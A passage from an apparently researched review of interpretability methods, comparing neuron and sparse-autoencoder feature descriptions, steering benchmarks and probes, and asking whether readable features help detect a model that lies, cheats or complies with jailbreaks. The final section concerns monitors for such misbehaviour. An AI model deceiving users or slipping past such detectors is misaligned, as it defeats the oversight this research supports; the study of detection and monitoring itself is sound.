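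By 2026, the explainers were agents that could run experiments. Tigges and colleagues' third test is good evidence that their agents' descriptions capture something real, since a model had to write activating text from the description alone rather than pick it from a prepared set. But the test measures the top of the neuron's activation range, so a description that leads to extremely strong activations may still miss half of the other times the neuron fires.

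The 95% accuracy is less informative, because random text contains few near misses and is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. Even at that accuracy, most of the passages the judge model picks from ordinary text could be wrong. If 3% of passages activate the neuron and the judge model is right 95% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages, only about 37% of the passages it picks will activate the neuron.

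The test with simulated activations has the advantage of weighting each error by how much it hurts the model. A description can do well despite getting many tokens wrong, as long as it doesn't miss the few important ones. But the 73% is a share of the most damage a simulation could undo, and it applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

### Leaving out the weak activations

Bricken and colleagues scored neurons across their whole activation range, whereas Tigges and colleagues concentrated on the extremes, above the 97th percentile on the positive side and below the 3rd on the negative side. A neuron whose strongest activations follow a clear pattern but whose middling ones don't would do badly under the 2023 procedure and well under the 2026 one.

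They justify this choice by showing that the model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they kept the most strongly activated neurons for each token and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. For example, if the original loss were 2, the model would typically have given the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and the rise would lower that to about 12.8%. The average change is small, but it can hide serious damage to the predictions for a few tokens.

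The 7.8% figure understates the share of active neurons the model kept, because Tigges and colleagues left one group untouched, a shared expert that is active on every token. Once inneratom-ai counted those neurons, the share was about 18%. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. They also measured 22 other open models. In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has no expert groups, the figure was 21.5%.

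A neuron can also be among the most strongly active on a particular token without being near the top of its own range. When Choi and colleagues traced model behaviours back to neurons, some of the most influential neurons were less active than in their top examples, so the neurons' descriptions might not have covered what they were doing. The argument that strong activations matter most therefore applies better to the model's average loss than to any single behaviour.

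Cammarata accepts that his estimate depends heavily on how weak activations are treated. In his experience, they mostly come from things related to what the neuron responds to strongly. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. When he considers only strong activations, he estimates from relatively small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

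### One name, two Johns

Most of the earlier judges asked what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap ask what it does when it fires, and the answer can be much simpler. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which tries out neurons as detectors of harmful text, they explain that a neuron always adds the same pattern to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

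$$\text{contribution} = a \times w$$

The pattern $w$ is fixed after training, so the neuron can only push the model's state along $w$ or in the opposite direction, whatever text makes it fire.

For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when a prompt is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only these prompts would call the neuron polysemantic, because password cracking has nothing to do with the New Testament, while someone who saw only its output would say it has a single meaning. The neuron's description in Transluce's database, which is based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention "John".

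Each judge would be right about a different question. The output explains why the same neuron is useful in both places, but not whether the model is processing passwords or scripture. Finding out what a text is about still requires looking at the inputs or at other neurons. The shared name may also reflect a similarity as superficial as the shared letters behind the "Stark" feature in a random network.

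This distinction limits what we can conclude from the 1% figure about the 2023 verdict. A neuron that fires on five unrelated topics passes the output test if it adds one recognisable thing each time. The old objection was that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and Shone and Dunlap reinterpret that fact more than they refute it. However, they tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, which is stronger evidence than reading a list of words. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

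A neuron's output also has to be judged, and Shone and Dunlap read it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The lens estimates how a small change in the model's middle layers affects the words the model is ready to produce, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy estimates that corrupt the average. Their improved version gives less weight to these positions and filters out spurious words. A noisy lens could make a neuron falsely appear to add a second concept, or hide one that it adds.

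A tool that looks only at earlier text can make the opposite mistake of finding too many meanings. Cammarata's software had attributed unrelated meanings to the Titanic neuron, but on closer inspection the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

### What counts as one thing

The hardest change to check is in how judges group a neuron's activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that began in training by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity. A rater in 2023 who saw "iy" in one passage and "do it yourself" in another might well have marked the neuron as inconsistent.

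Watching a neuron develop during training supports this explanation better than examining only the finished neuron could. If its meanings appeared one after another, each close to the one before, that would be evidence against arbitrary packing. But a judge who already knows the later meaning can easily find a connection to it. Cats and cars, for example, share a V shape, and an ingenious judge could connect most pairs of things.

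Tigges and colleagues try to make the grouping less subjective by looking at circuits, the chains of connected parts through which a model computes something. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then sort these patterns into clusters they call modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is narrower than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

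Modes still depend on how finely a program divides the patterns. A useful check would be to mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons, present them as one neuron's, and record how often the judge finds a single function. If that happened often, a figure of 90% would mean little. The test is worth running because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons.

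Cammarata writes that the exact number depends on the threshold for weak activations, the layer and "what you view as 'one thing'", and that he would have left it out if early readers had not felt lost without one. He thinks the more important question is why several things share a neuron. This is a reasonable reply to someone who disputes whether the share is 85% or 92%, but a less satisfying one to someone who suspects that a different judge would have said 40%.

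### Can readable neurons explain a model?

Other researchers object more to the conclusions people draw from the readings than to the readings themselves. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports several such reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

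Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. Inneratom-ai allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons it had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
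| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person would still have to consider up to 286,000 of them for a single token and work out how they combine. Cammarata acknowledges that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap partly answer this for factual recall. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the computation is still readable even though it is spread out. This may not hold for long chains of reasoning.

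The choice of text could matter as much here as it did for BERT. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the real test of an explanation is how well it works on unfamiliar inputs, and suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

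Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to look for outside evidence, though it doesn't make the results wrong. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features and can be used to trace circuits. This paper and the Anthropic study support the return to neurons, but neither tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

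Inneratom-ai say they will test it next with a labelling study. To settle more than the first verdicts did, the study will need to use several judges who fix their definition of "one job" before they see the neurons, and to report how often those judges agree.

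## Do features with high scores give better control of the model?

A researcher who wanted to steer a model with the "John" neuron would need to know which name it promotes. An autointerpretation score doesn't test that, because it depends on when a feature fires, not on what the model does when a researcher steers it by turning the feature up. In an SAE, the encoder determines when a feature fires, but the feature's effect depends on its decoder direction and the model's later layers.

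### Swapping activations between prompts

A few months after OpenAI published its neuron descriptions, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested a sample of 300 that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. The researchers collected sentences that fit each description and sentences on which the neuron fires. The neurons fired on only 64% of the sentences that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the text on which they fired fit the descriptions. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test.

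To test the neurons' effects, the researchers copied activations from one prompt to another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should write 2024. Suppose a researcher replaces one neuron's activation on this prompt with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now write 2001.

The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer this way, so they swapped groups. They looked for descriptions that mention numbers, verbs, times or places, and ranked the neurons in a layer by the scores of those descriptions. They then swapped a growing share of the neurons, starting with the highest-scoring. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping neurons at random, and only the neurons chosen by descriptions about numbers did better.

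Another ranking worked much better. It put first the neurons that were most active on the relevant words and least active on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. This ranking also uses only information about when neurons fire, so the experiment doesn't show that firing patterns are useless for predicting effects. More likely, GPT-4's descriptions were too inaccurate to pick out the right neurons.

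### Scoring a feature by its effects

Paulo and colleagues developed a score for descriptions of what a feature does. They take passages that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where it fires. The model then continues the passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A language model reads each result and estimates how likely the description $z$ is as a statement of what the passage contains an unusual amount of. The intervention score is the average increase in the log probability:

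$$S = \text{average of } \log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \text{average of } \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})$$

If steering raises the probability of the description "reputation" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the score is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

Very strong steering would make almost any feature easy to describe, because the model would write the same few words every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength until each feature changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than features from an SAE with random directions, and higher than real features whose descriptions had been shuffled. The effects of real features were easier to describe in later layers, which are closer to the output, but random directions had no describable effect even there.

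In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature in that layer makes the model write words about reputation, but a description based on the text that activates it scored only 0.6 on detection. The feature fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and those places have little else in common.

The negative correlation means that features with easily described inputs have, on average, effects that are slightly harder to describe. It does not mean that a good description of a feature's inputs gives a wrong idea of its effect, because the two scores apply to different descriptions. The explainer wrote one from activating passages and the other from the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The correlation varied by layer, and there was little in the early layers or the last one.

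### Describing features from their output

If descriptions based on activating text miss a feature's effects, one remedy is to write descriptions from the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. In the first, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final internal state into token scores, and show an explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. In the second, they amplify the feature on 32 random prompts and show the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

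To test each description, a language model judge read three sets of texts, one produced by steering with the feature and two by steering with other random features. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. A separate test measured whether the feature fired more on sentences written to fit the description than on neutral ones.

Descriptions from activating text did better on the input test, and descriptions from the output did better on the steering test, often by a wide margin. Transluce's neuron descriptions, each chosen for having the best simulation score of many attempts, did best of all on the input test but worse than the output-based descriptions on the steering test. Choosing descriptions by simulation score therefore doesn't make them good guides to controlling the model. Combining both kinds of evidence generally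 worked best.

For example, one feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Together, these observations suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A description of only what activates the feature, or only what it promotes, would not reveal this.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 SAE features and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the rest, the output description was more general or covered another aspect of the feature. They included only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so the share with no clear relation may be higher among features in general. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that only about 15% of features seemed to need a description of their output, but they were asking which description explained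 the feature better, not whether the two differed.

Output descriptions can also help researchers find text that activates a feature. The researchers wrote prompts based on the output tokens of SAE features recorded as never firing, and activated 62% of those trained on the residual stream. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token, so they don't show that the features do anything in ordinary text.

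### Simpler methods steer better

To be useful for control, a feature also has to work well compared with other ways of changing what a model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with several of these methods on two Gemma models in *AxBench*. They took 500 descriptions of SAE features for each of four model layers and used each description as a concept to add to the model's answers. To add a concept with the SAE, they amplified the feature with that description.

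One of the simplest alternatives, difference in means, takes the average internal state on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The researchers then steer the model by adding $w$ to its state. Unlike an SAE, this method needs labeled examples, and Wu and colleagues used 144 for each concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed, trains a single direction to both detect the concept and steer the model.

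A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

It is 0 if any rating is 0. The table gives averages across the four layers, along with the AUROC for detecting the concept in text, where 0.5 is chance.

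| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE's average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six included the concept, followed the instruction and was readable, because any answer with no rating of 0 scores at least 1. For prompting, the share must be at least 45%.

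The comparison also shows that detecting a concept well doesn't guarantee steering it well. Probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

But an SAE feature can fail this test because its description is wrong. A feature that promotes words about war but is described as "business competition" will get a low score, however reliably it makes the model write about war. The supervised methods don't have this problem, because they learn from examples of the concept itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated descriptions focused too much on single tokens and were at least partly responsible for the SAEs' poor results.

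### Ninety SAEs and two scores

Wang and colleagues used the same steering test to ask whether SAEs with higher autointerpretation scores give better control. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 on each of three models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. For each SAE, they averaged the autointerpretation scores and the steering scores across 100 features.

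The autointerpretation score came from SAEBench's version of detection, which tests each description on 14 passages and gives the share of correct answers. Ten of the passages were random, so a judge that always answered "none" would usually score 10/14, or 71%.

They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of SAEs and subtracts the share that the two scores rank in opposite orders from the share they rank the same way. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs ranked the same way is

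$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.298}{2} \approx 0.65$$

In a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher autointerpretation score would therefore also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% confidence interval for tau corresponds to a range of 58% to 71%.

The relationship varied between groups of SAEs. The two scores ranked 73% of pairs the same way for SAEs on Qwen-2.5-3B, but only 61% for those on Gemma-2-2B. The figure was 77% for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and 39% for those with about 520, but each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, and the 39% could easily be due to chance. When the researchers compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, tau fell to 0.17 on average, and its confidence interval included zero. Part of the overall relationship may therefore arise because sparser SAEs tend to do better on both tests.

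These figures compare whole SAEs, so a researcher can't use them to choose a feature within one SAE. An SAE could have a high average on both tests even if its most interpretable features were bad for steering. This is plausible because Arad and colleagues found that few features both respond to the tokens their directions stand for and promote those tokens.

The two scores also share some errors. Language models judged both, and the steering judge looked for the concept named in the description that the autointerpretation test had produced. A bad description lowers both scores, which would create some correlation between them even if interpretability had no effect on control. Some descriptions were also too vague to test. For example, a judge would struggle to say whether steering toward "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts" had worked.

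### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs did badly on *AxBench* partly because many of the features were unsuitable for steering. Their output score identifies suitable ones with a single run of the model. They give it the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. Among the tokens that the feature's direction stands for, they take the one that now ranks highest, and calculate

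$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity over its value without steering. Most features in the first half of the model scored close to zero.

The table shows what happened on *AxBench* when they dropped features with low output scores, using two layers of the larger Gemma model.

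| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no features dropped | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but only part of it comes from choosing features. Their SAE results were 1.5 to 2.8 times as high as the original ones before they dropped any features, so some other difference in the set-up must have helped. Dropping features then multiplied the scores by 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The comparison with LoRA also favours the SAE, because the SAE average leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter. Steering toward those concepts would require another method.

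Wang and colleagues chose features in a way that ignores their meaning altogether. They measured how much amplifying a feature changes the probability $p$ of the model's most likely next token:

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

The researchers kept the features with the largest changes in either direction. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing features by output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on the same three models. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

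They then reported that the relationship between interpretability and steering had vanished, with a tau of −0.069, which means that 47% of pairs were ranked the same way. But this figure compares autointerpretation scores with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose that selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.45. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, but it has improved by 125% while the other has improved by 200%. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict which SAE will have the largest percentage improvement, and it could still predict which one steers best after selection.

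More recent work suggests that good evidence about a feature's inputs can help after all. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features with the tags that Stack Exchange users put on their posts, such as "baseball". They scored each match by how well the feature's firing predicted the tag, and kept the best 50 for each forum. With these features and labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA on *AxBench* but was still worse than prompting. They also used output scores to choose features, but skipping that step made little difference.

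This seems to conflict with *AxBench*, where choosing features with labeled examples did not improve steering. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the strongest matches. Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts were also common topics with simple names, which are easier to steer toward, and prompting improved with these labels too. However, in several steering tasks, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best set for producing it.

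A feature's neighbours, meaning other features with similar directions, also affect how easy it is to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how far they had to amplify refusal-related features to raise the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours generally needed less amplification. The strongest rank correlation was −0.55, and the correlation in the same layer of a smaller model was −0.29. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also adds 5 units along the other, so neighbours that promote the same behaviour can add to a feature's effect. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the feature produced the effect by itself.

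### How a causal test can mislead

Interventions can be misleading, even though they seem more trustworthy than descriptions because the researcher changes something and observes the result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention can have exactly the expected effect by using a part of the model that normally does nothing. The paper studied subspace patching, which copies the model's state along a chosen direction from one input to another.

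For example, imagine a model that should repeat the number $x$ that it receives. It has three internal numbers:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x$$

and its output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ affects the model's output. The model never uses $h_1$, and it does use $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always 0. Suppose we run the model on 3 and copy in parts of its state from a run on 7.

| What the researcher copies | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Output |
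|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| $h_1$ | 7, 0, 3 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| $h_3$ | 3, 0, 7 | 7 |
| The direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally | 5, 2, 3 | 7 |

The two runs differ along the combined direction because $h_1 + h_2$ is 3 in one and 7 in the other. Patching makes up the difference of 4 by adding 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. This moves information from $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, into $h_2$, which does. The output changes to 7, so it looks as if the researcher has found where the model stores the number.

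Removing the direction would set the internal numbers to 1.5, −1.5 and 3, and the output would fall to 0, just as if the model had lost the information, so this test wouldn't reveal the mistake. Testing $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately does reveal it, because neither has any effect alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported the same kind of illusion in real language models, both in completing a sentence with the right name and in recalling facts. They also showed a case in which patching worked properly, and did not conclude that researchers should abandon it.

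Zhengxuan Wu (who later led the work on *AxBench*) and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion was broad enough to include intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in real models resulted from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and tested the directions. Neither objection affects the arithmetic in the example. The two groups disagree about how often such illusions occur in practice and how to recognise them. Networks often spread one piece of information across many numbers, so a direction isn't necessarily misleading just because the model doesn't use part of it.

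The risk is greatest when researchers search for directions that have a desired effect, since the search can find combinations like the one in the table. SAE training doesn't select for effects, because its only aim is to reconstruct the model's activations. But choosing SAE features by their effects brings back some of the risk, especially if the test amplifies them far beyond their normal range. Both the output score and Wang and colleagues' measure use an amplification factor of 10. They can identify features that are good for steering, but finding out whether the model uses a feature in the same way on ordinary text requires testing it at the strengths it reaches on that text.

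## Do the scores predict which features help to catch misbehaviour?

A feature is useful for catching misbehaviour if it fires when the model lies, cheats or goes along with a harmful request, and stays off the rest of the time. It doesn't have to change the model's output, as a feature used for steering does. An autointerpretation score also depends on when a feature fires, so it has a better chance of predicting how well the feature detects misbehaviour than how well it steers the model.

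Researchers calculate the scores on ordinary text, which may contain no misbehaviour by the model. A feature that fires on stories about liars could get an excellent score with the description "deception" and still not fire when the model itself deceives a user. One way to find out whether a feature helps is to use it for a specific task and compare its performance with that of other methods on the same task.

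### Eight measures of an SAE

*SAEBench* is the standard collection of such tasks. Its developers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, and evaluated them on eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Autointerpretation | Whether a language model can predict from a feature's description which passages activate it |
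| Probing | How well a probe detects a labeled property from one, two or five features |
| Absorption | How often other features take over part of a feature's job |
| Editing | Whether swapping features changes one fact, such as a city's country, and leaves others alone |
| Bias removal | Whether removing a few features rids a biased classifier of its bias |
| Targeted damage | Whether removing the features for one profession harms only the probe for that profession |
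| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other subjects |

Of the scores, probing comes closest to testing whether features help to catch misbehaviour. It uses 35 tasks, each of which is to tell whether a text has a certain property. For each task, the software finds the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, then trains a probe on the top few. The tasks cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that an SAE has a feature for deception.

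The SAEs with the best autointerpretation scores are often not the ones that do best on the tasks. As dictionaries grew, autointerpretation scores generally rose for every design, but absorption got worse and most designs became worse at removing bias. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception, as their absorption increased only slightly and they generally became better at removing bias. The developers suspect that feature splitting is the cause. If a large SAE has separate features for female nurses, female lawyers and so on, each one is easy to describe, but removing a few of them leaves most of the information about gender in place.

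Flaws in the tasks may explain part of this disagreement. Chanin tested the bias-removal measure on artificial data with known features and found that it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. The targeted-damage measure, at its usual setting, barely correlated with how well an SAE recovered the true features. The trend in absorption is harder to dismiss, because Chanin and colleagues had already found it in 2024 with a different version of the measure.

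The measures also rank SAEs differently. When Chanin ranked four very different SAEs by each of the more informative measures, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. For four similar SAEs, it was 0.08. Small errors can easily reorder a list of four, and these averages cover all the more informative measures, not just autointerpretation. Even so, a researcher choosing between similar SAEs can't assume that the SAE that scores best on one measure will do well on another.

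Another of Chanin's experiments shows which measures could be related. He shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that each feature fired at the same times but had another feature's direction. He also made an SAE with random weights and about the same number of active features.

| | Autointerpretation | Probing, five features | Editing | Bias removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
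| Same SAE, shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling ruined editing and bias removal but had no effect on autointerpretation or probing, which depend only on when features fire. So a researcher can't use autointerpretation to tell that a feature has the wrong direction, but a wrong direction wouldn't matter for detection. The table also shows that the autointerpretation score has little room to vary. A judge that always answered "none" would score about 0.71 on this test. The trained SAE beat that by only about 0.08, and the random one didn't beat it.

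The two scores can disagree even though both depend on the same half of the SAE. The autointerpretation score is normally an average over 1,000 randomly chosen features, while the probing score depends on the few features that best match each label. An SAE could have thousands of clear features but none for the behaviour that a researcher wants to catch.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

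Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of SAE features as detectors, reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and replicated their main results on Llama-3.1-8B.

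Their SAE probes used the features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. For feature $i$, the difference is

$$d_i = \left|\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{yes}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{no}}\right|$$

where the two terms are its average activations on texts with each answer. They usually kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a simple classifier on them. The competing methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the model's activations directly.

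The researchers expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as when there are few training examples or the labels are unreliable. An ordinary probe can then pick up coincidences in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

To test this, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods on each dataset and uses the one that does best on validation data, examples set aside for making that choice. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new examples. When the validation data didn't resemble the test data, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

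| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probes chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, slightly worse results overall |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of answers "yes" | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels randomly flipped | No average gain |
| Changed text | Eight datasets with translations, altered names and other changes | SAE probes often worse |

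A good description of a feature can fail to predict how well the feature performs on changed text. One feature, accurately described as firing on mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. An autointerpretation test on English passages would not have revealed this problem.

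Descriptions can also hide good detectors. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as responding to "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who searched the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. By contrast, the best feature for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency was probably relying on a coincidence in the data. Its AUROC was 0.782, but its description was about strings of numbers and mathematical notation.

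Descriptions did help a little when the researchers used them to discard features. For three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly with changed text, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the text.

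When misbehaviour is rare, the AUROC understates how much the differences between detectors matter. Suppose each detector's readings follow two equally wide bell curves, one for harmless responses and one for harmful ones, and we set the alarm to go off for one harmless response in 1,000. If 100 out of 100,000 responses are harmful, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 58 of them and one with an AUROC of 0.94 catches about 19, while each raises about 100 false alarms.

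Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones. They used one dataset, and their SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole text, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary methods use the whole text too, by learning how much weight to give each token. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by promising results" several times, until they found a stronger method to compare with.

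### Harmful requests, with and without labels

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a task closer to safety work. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that contained jailbreaks. The final test used kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, and SAEs did worse. The team had expected probes built from readable features to cope better with new jailbreaks, because they would rely less on accidental details of the old ones. After this and other results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

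Both studies show that SAE features as a group have little advantage when labeled examples are available. They don't show whether clearer features are better detectors than less clear ones, since Kantamneni and colleagues chose features in their main experiments by activations on labeled examples, regardless of the features' descriptions.

Descriptions matter more when there are no labels. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could detect harmful text without training. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

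This result is the best evidence here that readability helps with detection. If the descriptions and examples had been uninformative, neurons chosen using them should not have beaten a keyword search. But the agent could use several kinds of evidence at once, so we can't tell how much the descriptions contributed or whether a higher-scoring description would have led to a better neuron.

*AxBench* suggests that choosing SAE features by their descriptions leads to worse concept detection. When researchers used labeled examples to choose the features instead, the features detected concepts almost as well as a trained probe. Most of the SAE's disadvantage therefore came from choosing the wrong feature when a better one existed. Labeled examples can solve that problem, but someone who has them can also train a probe.

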